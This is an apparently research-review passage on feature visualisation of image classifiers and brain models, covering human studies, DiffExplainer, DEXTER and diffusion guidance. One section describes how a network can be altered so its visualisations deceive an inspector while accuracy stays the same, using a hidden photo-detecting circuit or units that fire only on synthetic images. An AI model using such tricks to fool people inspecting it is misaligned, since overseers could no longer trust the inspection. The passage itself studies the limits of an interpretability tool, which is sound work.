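| 2017 method | Typical balance of broad and fine waves, and correlations between colours | Repeated patterns | Fine detail, and patterns that need an exact position or angle | Thousands of steps per image |
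| MACO | Average magnitude of every wave | Filler, because every wave has to appear | A preference for unusually strong or weak detail | 23–28 seconds per image |
| VITAL | Features of about 50 photographs chosen for the neuron | Anything those photographs share | Preferences that the photographs do not show | About 40 seconds for an output neuron, 2–3 minutes for a hidden one |
| DGN-AM | A generator trained on all of ImageNet | Things that usually appear together | Anything that the generator cannot draw | Training the generator once, then running it at every step |

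The times come from Görgün and colleagues. The type of information a method uses matters more than the amount. MACO's average magnitudes are the same for every neuron and contain no objects, so they cannot add grass to an image of a lawn mower. If grass appears in a MACO image, it is there because it raised the activation during the search, though the transparency map may still be needed to tell it from filler. VITAL has no generator, but without relevance scores it can copy grass from its reference photographs, which is even more direct than the way DGN-AM's generator can add it. Görgün and colleagues repeat Olah and colleagues' objection to learned priors, but VITAL has the same problem for output neurons.

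On the other hand, a search that takes little from photographs can easily produce images that people cannot interpret. The 2017 method's images for a ViT may contain no grass taken from photographs and still be useless to a viewer. DGN-AM doesn't fully solve this problem, since its images also became less clear for deeper networks.

Every prior also lowers activation somewhat. Fel and colleagues measured this on FlexiViT by removing MACO's components one after another. The complete method gave the target neuron an average score of 5.1. Removing the transparency map and the random crops raised the score to 8.2, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7. The 2017 method reached 3.2 with its transformations and 12.4 without them. Fixing the magnitudes lowered activation very little here, whereas the transformations lowered it by more than half. The transformations also made the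 images more like photographs, which supports the earlier finding that the most natural image and the most activating image are often different.

Neither Fel's team nor Görgün's included a generator in their comparisons. Fel's team left out methods with learned priors because these would inevitably score better on similarity to photographs. That is reasonable, but their tables therefore show only which method is best among those without a generator. A fair comparison between methods with and without a generator would have to use the same neurons, report the activations and test whether people learn anything correct about the network.

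### Can people predict what a neuron will respond to?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski and her colleagues tested the images from the 2017 method. Participants saw synthetic images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. One photograph produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

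With synthetic images, participants were right 82% of the time (±4 points), compared with 50% for guessing, so the images helped. But participants were more accurate, faster and more confident when the examples were real photographs that strongly activated the channel. This advantage held across most layers, for experts and lay people, and for channels chosen by hand or at random. When participants saw only one example, accuracy with synthetic images fell to 65%, again lower than with photographs.

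This task favours photographs in one respect. If a channel responds to lawn mowers, the photographs that activate it most will often show grass, and so will the correct answer. A participant who wrongly thinks the channel responds to grass will still choose correctly. The task therefore hardly tests the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they separate what causes a channel to respond from what merely appears alongside it.

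Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph matters to a neuron. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the neuron more. The copies were otherwise identical, so general resemblance was no help. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report in *Don't trust your eyes* that the 2021 study found no evidence that a widely used visualisation method gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives. This result is more damaging than Borowski's, because the task should have suited synthetic images.

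Fel and colleagues adapted the covered-photograph task to test MACO. In a pilot with 42 people, those who had seen no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. For the main study, they recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each of the remaining 174 judged 57 pairs, covering 19 categories in VGG16, ResNet-50 and a ViT. Participants saw visualisations from MACO with or without the transparency map, visualisations from the 2017 method, or no visualisations.

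MACO's images with the map roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no images, which would raise a person's accuracy from 50% to about 67%. The odds were also about 1.5 times those with the 2017 method. Judging by the figures, the 2017 method helped slightly, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 56%, but its difference from no images wasn't statistically significant. Adding the map made no significant difference. The ViT was the hardest network to predict. No group saw real photographs as examples, so the study doesn't show whether MACO closed the gap that Borowski found.

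In Görgün and colleagues' main study, 58 people rated how well images matched a category name or a set of reference photographs, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three parts. For hidden neurons, however, the reference photographs were ones that strongly activated the neuron, and VITAL is designed to match such photographs. High ratings show that its images resembled them, but not that participants could predict the neuron's response to anything else. The team also ran a version of the covered-photograph task, and VITAL did best in that too.

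None of these studies included images from DGN-AM or PPGN, so the 2021 results do not directly apply to them. A generator's images would probably do better than those of the 2017 method in Borowski's task, since they look more like the photographs participants chose between. But any grass the generator added would also help participants choose the right photograph. The covered-photograph task would be a better test, because a participant misled by the grass would choose the wrong copy. Gale and colleagues showed people PPGN images but did not test whether the images help to predict the network. In 2026, people rated MACO's images alongside images from diffusion models.

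### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues found two ways to change a network so that its visualisations were wrong but its behaviour on photographs stayed the same. This would matter if, for example, a regulator relied on feature visualisation to inspect a company's network.

One is a small circuit added to the network. Suppose that neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. A separate classifier E looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The circuit can then compute

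A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, the first part is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, the second part is zero and A equals D. The new neuron A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a doughnut.

The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, including on images from the middle of a search. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit for every output neuron of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet). This let them shuffle all the visualisations while reducing the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the search produce the *Mona Lisa* by storing the picture in the weights of D.

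The other way needs no classifier. Geirhos and colleagues added units that become active only when the activation exceeds the level any natural image produces. Searches usually push the activation far beyond that level, and the added units then dominate the gradient. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 channels nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

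Using a generator would make these tricks harder but would not rule them out. The classifier has to tell synthetic images from photographs, and DGN-AM's images are different enough that one could probably train it to do so. With a more realistic generator, the classifier would either miss some synthetic images or disrupt the network's responses to some photographs. The generator also limits the false pictures to those it can produce. But a generator trained on ImageNet could easily produce a doughnut in place of a feather, and the doughnut would look more convincing than one made without a generator.

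The silent units respond only when the activation is high enough. XDream's images would usually trigger them, but a search that stays within the range of photographs would not. The units can also be set to respond at a lower level, as Geirhos and colleagues did for a network trained to resist misleading inputs, reducing its accuracy by about 0.1 points. They note that the same approach could also corrupt the set of photographs that activate a neuron most.

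### A check on unaltered networks

Most networks contain no such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for ordinary ones. If a synthetic image shows what makes a network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, in the earlier layers as well as the last. They tested this on Inception-V1 with images made by the 2017 method, using ten images for each of ten randomly chosen categories. In every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for a photograph. They rescaled the correlations so that two photographs of the same category would score 1 on average and two of different categories would score 0.

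The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A cat image with odd colours could reasonably differ from photographs in the layers that respond to colours and edges. But the mismatch extended to layers that respond to parts of objects, where a useful image ought to match. It was also larger than the mismatch they found when they replaced ImageNet's photographs with two less familiar image sets, so ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain it.

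Images from a generator would probably score higher, because they have natural colours and textures and often show a single object in a typical position. Position matters because the comparison covers the activations at every point in the image. But a higher score would not show that the images were more informative. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs of cows all show grass. A visualisation of realistic cows on grass would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the neuron responds to cows. A generator is especially likely to produce such an image, so the check is least useful for methods that use one.

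### How much can a maximum reveal?

The third part of the paper is a proof. Geirhos and colleagues treat a neuron as a function f that gives each image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the search works perfectly, so the user knows which images give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. They then ask how well the user can predict f(x) for a new image x.

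Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values always gives an error of at most half the range. The proof shows that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For every function f, there is another function with exactly the same two images and values for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range.

To see why, suppose a neuron has only one input, x, and its activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The activation might stay near 0 until x = 0.99 and then rise sharply, or rise sharply at x = 0.01 and stay near 1. Both versions have the same visualisation, but at x = 0.5 the first is almost inactive and the second is almost fully active.

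In general, the user cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum. This remains true if the function is known to be convex, or to rise steadily with every input. The user can predict activations reliably only under very strong assumptions, for example that the function is constant or a straight line in one variable. If the user knows a low limit on how quickly the activation can change, they can tell which end of the range is closer, but they cannot predict the exact value.

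The proof concerns the worst case. Real neurons may be much more predictable than the functions it allows, so it is consistent with Borowski's participants beating chance by a wide margin. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces neurons that are hard to predict. They found preliminary evidence that simplicity helps. Among 84 units in Inception-V1, people more easily predicted those whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (an absolute correlation of 0.36). A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole path of the search, showed no such relationship.

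Restricting the search to a generator's images does not remove the limit. The activation a(G(y)) is a function of the code, and the search finds only its peak, so two neurons can share that peak and still respond differently to other codes. The user knows even less about images outside the generator's range, because the true maximum may be among them. Sampling many images with PPGN gives more examples, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ elsewhere. Including images with middling activations would help more, but activation maximisation is not designed to find them.

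Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, such as looking at real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues worked this way in 2016, when they used real videos to test a clue from synthesised ones.

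## Finding a prompt that makes a diffusion model activate the neuron, 2024 to 2025

DGN-AM's generator was trained only on ImageNet. By 2024, researchers could download much larger generators that make images from written prompts, and they began to visualise a neuron by searching for a prompt whose image activates it. The resulting images look like photographs, and in some versions the prompt is also readable.

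### How a prompt becomes an image

These generators are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. The most widely used kind works on a latent, a compressed form of the image, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. The process starts with a latent of random numbers, and a denoising network repeatedly removes some of the noise until the latent is clean. The prompt influences every step. CLIP's text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, looks up a list of numbers for each one, and converts these lists into an embedding of the whole prompt. The denoising network receives this embedding through cross-attention, which links each region of the latent to the tokens most relevant to it.

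### Searching over prompts with DiffExplainer

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that adjusts the prompt, whereas DGN-AM adjusted the code. The program keeps the diffusion model and the target network fixed and changes the numbers for one or more tokens. The simplest prompt has a single learned token between the start and end markers. This token can take any values, so it need not correspond to a word. The researchers can also fix part of the prompt, for example as "A texture of", to see which textures activate a neuron.

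A code always gives the same image, whereas a prompt gives a different image for each starting noise. Write v for the learned tokens, z for the noise and G(v, z) for the image. The search for a hidden neuron is then

v* = argmax over v of E[a(G(v, z))],

where E is the average over z. With a single fixed z, the search overfits and finds a prompt that works only for that noise, so the program draws new noise at every step of the search. For an output neuron, it maximises the average log probability of the category, log p(c|G(v, z)), as in PPGN. There is no separate penalty for unnatural images, because the diffusion model supplies the entire prior.

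Calculating the gradient is harder than in DGN-AM, whose generator runs only once per image. Let z₀ be the starting noise, e the embedding and zₛ₊₁ the latent after denoising step s. Since e enters at every step, its gradient is a sum:

∂a/∂e = Σₛ (∂zₛ₊₁/∂e)ᵀ · ∂a/∂zₛ₊₁,

where ∂zₛ₊₁/∂e covers only the direct effect of e on that step. Backpropagation therefore has to pass through every denoising step, and an ordinary diffusion model may need hundreds. Pennisi and colleagues used a latent consistency model, a faster variant that needs fewer than ten.

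### Flowers instead of bees

The first comparison between DiffExplainer and older methods used CaffeNet's output neurons. DGN-AM's image for "ostrich" showed ostriches, while DiffExplainer's emphasised the legs. For "bee", DiffExplainer produced flowers with no bee. For "dog sled", it produced dogs, snow and trees, and for "flagpole", the American flag.

Pennisi and colleagues conclude that DGN-AM hides such biases because it can produce only images like those its generator learned from. This is too strong, as the same generator had drawn cut-up and recoloured objects for neurons trained on them. DiffExplainer's images suggest that flowers can be enough for CaffeNet to choose "bee". But they don't show that flowers activate the neuron more than a bee would, since the paper compares how the images look, not their activations. DiffExplainer's search may also have stopped at a poor solution.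 Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that its success depends on the random start and that it sometimes produces unclear images.

A network with a known bias provides a better test. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to estimate age from photographs of faces and deliberately linked each age range to one ethnic group, for example people in their twenties to East Asian faces. DiffExplainer's images showed the expected group for each age range, along with age-related details. This is good evidence that the method can reveal a strong bias, though the researchers again judged the images by eye.

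### Deciding automatically whether a neuron is spurious

A neuron is called core for a category if it responds to the object itself, and spurious if it responds to something that often appears with the object, such as the rocks around a marmot. Salient ImageNet, a 2022 dataset, includes human labels of "core" or "spurious" for the five most important neurons per category in the second-to-last layer of Robust ResNet-50, a network trained to resist misleading inputs. Pennisi and colleagues tried to reproduce these labels without human labellers.

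For each neuron, they searched for a prompt that raised both its activation and the probability of the category. They generated ten images from the prompt, and two other networks located and outlined the named object in each. If the object filled more than a set share of the image on average, the program labelled the neuron "core". Otherwise, it labelled the neuron "spurious". The generator can cause a wrong label. If a neuron responds only to rocks but the diffusion model tends to put a marmot on them, the program will label the neuron "core".

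They tested 90 categories, 15 for each possible number of spurious neurons from zero to five. For animals, the program agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time when a category's five neurons were all core or all spurious. Agreement was also high for objects. It fell to about 50% for mixed categories, which have an average of 2.5 spurious neurons out of five, so random guessing would do as well. The method may therefore detect whether a network relies on the object at all, but not which neurons are responsible. This is probably because all five searches for a category also maximise that category's probability. Pennisi and colleagues instead attribute the low agreement to the quality of the human labels.

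In a user study, 100 computer science students rated how closely an image resembled the highlighted part of a real photograph, on a scale from 1 to 5. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08. Images from feature attack, which alters a photograph's pixels to raise a neuron's activation, averaged 2.40. The difference is statistically significant, but 3.08 is close to the middle of the scale, and the study included no images from DGN-AM or any other generator.

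### From learned numbers to real words

A learned token that matches no word is hard to interpret except through its images. Pennisi and colleagues also tried restricting it to real words, and for Robust ResNet-50's "bee" neuron this gave "a picture of flower cluster". Several of the same researchers developed the idea into a full method, which Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, describe. DEXTER works as follows:

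1. The program places a learned list of 768 numbers in front of a sentence with a blank, such as "a picture of a ___". A longer version has six blanks.
2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, gives each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary a score for each blank. The learned numbers shift its choice away from the words it would normally favour.
3. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. For backpropagation, it treats the choice as a smooth weighting of all the words, because picking a single word outright gives no useful gradient.
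4. A conversion table finds the same word in CLIP's vocabulary. A word with no match becomes a list of zeros, which is useless as a prompt, so the search learns to avoid it.
5. Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, turns the completed sentence into an image in four denoising steps.
6. The target network processes the image, and backpropagation adjusts the learned numbers. Every network in the chain stays fixed.

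The activation loss can cover several neurons at once. The program adds −n to the loss for each hidden neuron with activation n, and −log n for each class neuron (an output neuron, after the softmax), where n is a probability. With two class neurons, the loss is −log n₁ − log n₂, which is lowest when both probabilities are 0.5 because they cannot add up to more than one. The logarithm keeps the two in balance, as the extra penalty did when DGN-AM visualised pairs. The loss for hidden neurons is a plain sum, which does not balance them.

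The gradient from the target network turned out to be too weak to guide the search by itself. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore gave each blank a provisional target word and added a second term to the loss:

L = Σ l(nₖ) − Σ log sᵢ,

where l(nₖ) is the activation loss for neuron k and sᵢ is the probability that BERT gives to the target word for blank i. In an example from conference slides by Carnemolla and colleagues, the target word starts as "human", chosen at random. BERT fills the blank with "flower", Stable Diffusion draws one, and the classifier labels it a bee. "Flower" then becomes the target word, and BERT learns to predict it more often until the program finds something better. To reduce the influence of lucky images, the program compares a word's average loss over all its appearances with the best loss so far. This protects less against a word that gets a lucky image the first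 time it appears, since its average then consists of one result.

### Do the words activate the classifier?

Carnemolla and colleagues compared ways of writing a prompt for 30 Salient ImageNet categories, 15 with only spurious neurons among the top five and 15 with only core neurons. They generated 100 images per category and counted how many Robust ResNet-50 assigned to it:

| Source of the prompt | Spurious categories | Core categories | Average |
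|---|---|---|---|
| Category name | 43.1% | 86.4% | 64.7% |
| ChatGPT's description | 41.2% | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| DEXTER, one word | 34.0% | 53.9% | 43.9% |
| DEXTER, several words | 63.0% | 87.9% | 75.4% |
| DEXTER, several words but no target words | 15.5% | 8.1% | 11.8% |

With prompts of several words, DEXTER clearly helped for the spurious categories, where the surroundings matter more. For the core categories, it did barely better than using the category's name as the prompt. Results varied greatly between categories. The measure counts correct classifications, so it does not show how strongly each image activated the neuron.

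Ten of the 15 core categories have one-word names, such as "lion" and "cello". According to the per-category figures, those ten names score high enough to bring the average across all 15 to 63.7%, even if the other five categories scored zero. The one-word search reached only 53.9%, so it must often have missed a better word, assuming that BERT's vocabulary contains all ten names.

This matters most for hidden neurons, because Carnemolla and colleagues used the one-word version for them and a hidden neuron has no name to compare the result with. For the "dog sled" category, none of the images for the five most important hidden neurons included a sled. Salient ImageNet supports this result, as it also labels all five neurons as spurious. For an unlabelled neuron, one could check the search by trying every word. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images and a written report in about 15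 seconds on three powerful processors, so generating one image for each of the 30,522 words would take a little over an hour on the same equipment. The search itself takes about ten minutes per category.

### Are the images better than older ones?

Carnemolla and colleagues also scored images from five methods with CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to estimate whether an image is closer to the phrase "Good photo" or "Bad photo". A second version adds the category's name to both phrases.

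| | Photo quality | Photo quality with the category's name |
|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| DGN-AM | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEXTER | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The diffusion models did best, as expected from generators that produce photographic images. But Mahendran and Vedaldi's hand-designed priors also beat DGN-AM, contrary to the visual comparisons in the 2016 paper, so the measure is hard to trust for ranking activation maximisation methods. It may also favour DEXTER because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder.

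In a study, 100 paid online workers compared generated images with the highlighted regions of real photographs. They more often saw a similar meaning or context in DEXTER's images, and a similar shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER, and the overall difference between the methods was significant (p = 0.032). The kinds of similarity they saw fit the design of the methods, since DEXTER uses words, which usually name kinds of things, while DiffExplainer's unrestricted tokens can also capture patterns that have no name. DiffExplainer's images for hidden neurons were often abstract patterns, which could mean that the images were unrealistic or that they showed more accurately what those neurons respond to.

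### Finding spurious cues

DEXTER's words are most useful when a classifier relies on the background. The Waterbirds dataset mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. None of the eight words names a bird. For a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with few blond men, it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". Each word came from a separate run that excluded the words found earlier.

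Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to correct the classifiers. CLIP compared every training photograph with the words for each class. If a landbird's photograph was closer to the waterbird words, for example, the program put it in the group of landbirds on water. They retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on the group with the worst results. The table gives accuracy for the worst group, with the overall average in brackets:

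| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% (94.9%) | 62.6% (97.3%) |
| Same retraining, with the true groups | 90.0% (93.3%) | 89.9% (91.5%) |
| B2T | 90.4% (93.2%) | 90.7% (92.1%) |
| LADDER | 89.2% (89.8%) | 92.4% (93.1%) |
| DEXTER | 91.3% (91.7%) | 90.5% (92.0%) |

B2T takes keywords from captions of misclassified photographs, and LADDER uses a language model to suggest biases from low-confidence predictions. DEXTER did about as well as both, although it found its words without any photographs. Carnemolla and colleagues describe DEXTER as needing no data, but this is true only of finding the words. Sorting the photographs and retraining the classifier both require the training set.

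This is some of the best evidence for prompt search, because Waterbirds has a known bias and the words identify it. The bias is also ideal for the method, since you can name it with a single common word.

### Written explanations of a classifier

DEXTER can also produce a report on a class. It collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class, and GPT-4o mini, a language model that accepts images, writes a one-sentence caption for each. A second instance of the model writes the report from these captions and has to end it with a verdict on whether the class is biased.

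Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on classifiers that distinguish faces of people aged 20 to 29 from those aged 50 to 59. They trained one classifier on equal numbers of men and women, and another on data that over-represented men in the younger group and women in the older group. The reports correctly described both classes as biased for the skewed classifier and neither as biased for the balanced one.

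The reasons were less reliable. The report on the younger class of the skewed classifier began with skin tone and idealised facial features, neither of which the researchers had manipulated, and mentioned the excess of men last, calling it a "slight focus". The report on the older class correctly identified the excess of women. But it also said the classifier favoured lighter skin and youthful features because of society's ideas about attractiveness, a causal claim that a set of captions cannot support.

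The remarks on skin tone could reflect the classifier, the faces that Stable Diffusion usually draws, or the language model's expectations about bias in AI. The instructions to the captioning model could also have encouraged these remarks, since they included describing the ethnicity and age of any person. Giving the second model captions of faces generated without the classifier would help separate these causes. If its report still mentioned skin tone, the classifier would be an unlikely source.

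The 100 online workers gave the reports an average of 4.01 out of 5 for identifying whether the classifier was biased. But the workers already knew the answer from the questions, so their ratings measure how well the reports matched it. The ratings do not show that a reader could have discovered the bias from the report or spotted the unsupported claims.

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested directly for invented claims. They extracted visual cues from the reports on the 30 ImageNet categories, added them to the prompt "a picture of a" followed by the category's name, and again counted correctly classified images. The average rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 7.4 to 25.2 percentage points. Scores rose for 20 categories, fell for three and stayed the same for seven, all of which were already at 100%.

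The gain suggests that many of the cues are relevant to the classifier, but they may simply help Stable Diffusion draw the object. For example, the prompt "A picture of a puck" gave no correctly classified images, and adding ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations raised the share to 79%. The classifier may rely on the hockey scene, or Stable Diffusion may draw a recognisable puck only when the prompt mentions hockey. Testing the classifier on photographs of pucks without a rink would distinguish the two. The test with generated images also covers only things that can appear in a picture, so it cannot check the reports' claims about causes.

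### What a prompt cannot specify

In DEXTER, the neuron influences the image mainly through the choice of words. Each word is chosen from 30,522 entries, so it conveys at most 15 bits of information, and six words convey at most about 89. Stable Diffusion and the random noise supply everything else, including the pose, the lighting and the surroundings. It is therefore easier to separate the neuron's contribution from the generator's in the words than in the image. If the prompt is "a picture of a flower", the search chose the flower, but Stable Diffusion probably added the garden behind it.

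Generating many images from one prompt helps a little in working out which details activate the neuron. If a detail varies between images while the activation stays high, it is evidently unnecessary, but a detail that appears in all of them could still be there only because the generator tends to include it.

Carnemolla and colleagues tried to rule out influence from BERT and Stable Diffusion by starting the search with a misleading target word, such as "lion" for the "tiger" neuron. The final prompts worked about as well as usual, with 76.8% of images correctly classified, compared with 75.4% normally. So the search can still find a good prompt after a misleading start, but the experiment doesn't test what Stable Diffusion adds to the image once the words are fixed.

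The limit is most serious for neurons that respond to features that are hard to describe, such as a particular curve or a texture at one scale. DiffExplainer's unrestricted tokens can express more than words can, but it can still generate only images that some prompt would produce. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a formal argument that prompts lose information in this way. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) introduces a more restricted method, which trains no prompt and instead uses a hierarchy of possible attributes supplied by a vision-language model. An attribute missing from the hierarchy cannot appear in the explanation.

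*DiG-IN* (2023) had already raised a more basic objection, that finding a prompt for what maximises a neuron is as hard as finding out what maximises it. It instead uses the neuron's activation to guide image generation directly.

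## Steering a diffusion model by the neuron's activation, 2023 to 2026

Guidance changes the picture directly, rather than through the few tokens of a prompt. At every denoising step, the program adds the gradient of the neuron's activation, so the unfinished image moves towards one that looks natural and strongly activates the neuron. Neither the user nor the program has to find a prompt.

### One guided step

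A diffusion model learns from photographs mixed with noise. Write x₀ for a clean image, ε for random noise and xₜ for the mixture at step t:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

where αₜ runs from almost 0 (nearly all noise) to 1 (clean). The denoising network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeats these steps:

1. The denoising network predicts the noise ε̂ in the current image xₜ.
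2. The program removes all of this noise at once, which gives an estimate of the finished image: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂)/√αₜ.
3. The target network processes x̂₀, and the program records the neuron's activation s(x̂₀).
4. Backpropagation through the target network and the denoising network shows how each value in xₜ affects that activation.
5. The program takes an ordinary denoising step, which removes only a little noise, and adds the gradient from step 4 multiplied by a guidance strength.

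Measuring the activation on the estimate x̂₀ works better than measuring it on xₜ directly, because x̂₀ looks more like a photograph and the target network has never learned to interpret pictures that are mostly noise. The estimate is blurry at first, since the diffusion model averages over all the images that the noisy picture could have come from, and it sharpens as the noise decreases.

In an invented example with √αₜ = 0.6 and √(1 − αₜ) = 0.8, a single pixel has a current value of 1.3 and a predicted noise of 0.5. Its estimated clean value is therefore (1.3 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1.5. Raising the current value by 1 would raise the activation by 2.7, and the ordinary denoising step would take the pixel to 1.32. With a guidance strength of 0.1, the program moves it to 1.32 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 1.59 instead.

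PPGN's Langevin update also combined a denoiser, the neuron's gradient and noise, but the noise was negligible. A diffusion model starts from pure noise, so each start can lead to a different picture. Its denoiser is also much better than PPGN's because it has learned to handle every level of noise.

The diffusion model is a softer constraint than DGN-AM's generator, which limited the search to images it could generate. Guidance can push any value in any direction, and the denoiser then pulls the result back towards natural images. If the guidance is too strong, the denoiser may not fully correct for it, and the search can end in something like a fooling image.

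### Brain regions as targets

Two groups applied guidance to the visual cortex in 2023. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, followed gradients from models of macaque area V4 and produced greyscale images. Luo, Wehbe and colleagues, in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, worked on human brain regions that respond to faces, places, bodies, words or food. Their method, BrainDiVE, produced complex scenes in colour.

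BrainDiVE cannot compute gradients through a real brain, so it uses a model fitted to brain responses. Shinkle and Lescroart later used a similar model without a generator. Luo and colleagues used data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people looked at thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner. Their main analyses cover four people who each saw 10,000 photographs three times. For each person, Luo and colleagues passed about 9,000 of the photographs through CLIP's image encoder and fitted a weighted sum of its outputs to each voxel's response. They kept the other 1,000 or so to test the model's predictions.

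The generator was Stable Diffusion with an empty prompt and 50 denoising steps. BrainDiVE changes the predicted noise instead of the image:

ε̂′ = ε̂ − √(1 − αₜ) · ∇[γ · (average predicted response of the chosen voxels)],

with γ = 130. Subtracting the gradient from the noise has the same effect as adding it to the image, because whatever the program doesn't count as noise stays in the picture. The encoder also sees a blend of the estimate and the current latent, √(1 − αₜ) · x̂₀ + (1 − √(1 − αₜ)) · xₜ. When √(1 − αₜ) is 0.9, early in the process, 90% of the blend is the estimate. Near the end, when little noise remains, nearly all of it is the current latent.

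Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each type of region and kept the 100 with the highest predicted response. They compared these with the 100 photographs that had drawn the strongest measured response. A version of CLIP then had to assign every image to one of the five categories. The table gives the percentage that it put in the region's own category, for two of the people scanned:

| | Faces | Places | Bodies | Words | Food |
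|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40 / 45 | 68 / 79 | 49 / 60 | 30 / 49 | 78 / 85 |
| BrainDiVE | 61 / 68 | 97 / 100 | 75 / 69 | 60 / 62 | 92 / 95 |

The generated images match the categories better in every case. One reason is that a photograph of a kitchen may also contain a face, and the classifier can choose only one label. The classifier is also closely related to the encoder that guided the images and was trained on the same collection, so it may be quicker than a person to recognise the features the encoder responds to.

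BrainDiVE can also show differences between brain regions thought to have the same function. The fusiform face area (FFA) and the occipital face area (OFA) both respond to faces. Human evaluators compared a set of images for each region and chose the one with more photorealistic faces, or said they were the same. Among the photographs that most activated each region, they chose the FFA's set in 34% to 45% of comparisons and the OFA's in 18% to 25%, depending on whose brain supplied the data. Among the generated images, they chose the FFA's set in 52% to 89% and the OFA's in 4% to 22%. The OFA's generated images had more animals and abstract shapes.

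Luo and colleagues then divided regions by grouping voxels with similar weights in the fitted model. Images generated for one part of the occipital place area showed mostly rooms and hallways, while those for the other showed outdoor views. Within the food regions, images for one group showed bread-like foods and images for the other showed colourful fruit and vegetables. Evaluators found the same differences in the photographs, but they were usually weaker. For example, evaluators judged the second food group's images to have more fruit and vegetables in 49% to 65% of comparisons between photographs and 64% to 80% of comparisons between generated images.

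This agreement supports the direction of each difference, because the photographs were ranked by measured brain activity, without a diffusion model. It does not confirm the size, since a search for the strongest response will exaggerate a slight preference and any quirk of the fitted model. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the generated images still need to be shown to people in a scanner. Until that is done, the images show only what excites a model of the brain.

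Their comparison with an older method, NeuroGen by Gu and colleagues, also shows how much the generator can affect the images. NeuroGen searches for images using BigGAN, which can generate only ImageNet's categories. For the FFA, the best photographs and BrainDiVE's images mostly showed human faces, but NeuroGen's had more animal faces. ImageNet has no category for people's faces, so the most likely explanation is that NeuroGen produced the closest match BigGAN could generate. The two methods also used different models of the brain, which could account for some of the difference.

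In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte (2025) kept the BrainDiVE procedure but changed the model of the brain. Their model lets each region draw on the parts of the image relevant to it. In one of the people scanned, it explained 60% of the explainable variation in brain activity, compared with 56% for a standard linear model. They generated 200 images for each group of regions and displayed the five with the highest predicted response. The images again showed the expected categories, so BrainDiVE's broad results don't depend on one model of the brain, though they could still depend on the diffusion model.

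### Which images should the program draw?

BrainDiVE maximises a response and relies on the diffusion model to keep the result natural, but it doesn't specify how to balance the two. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a preprint from May 2026, derives a balance from a definition of a good set of images.

Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, and let s(x) be the activation. An explanation of the neuron is a new distribution q(x), from which the program draws pictures to show the user. The preprint asks for two things. The average activation under q must reach a chosen level m, and q must otherwise stay as close to p as possible. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

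KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log[q(x)/p(x)],

which is zero when q and p are identical and grows as they separate. If natural images don't already reach the level m, the best choice is

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x))/Z,

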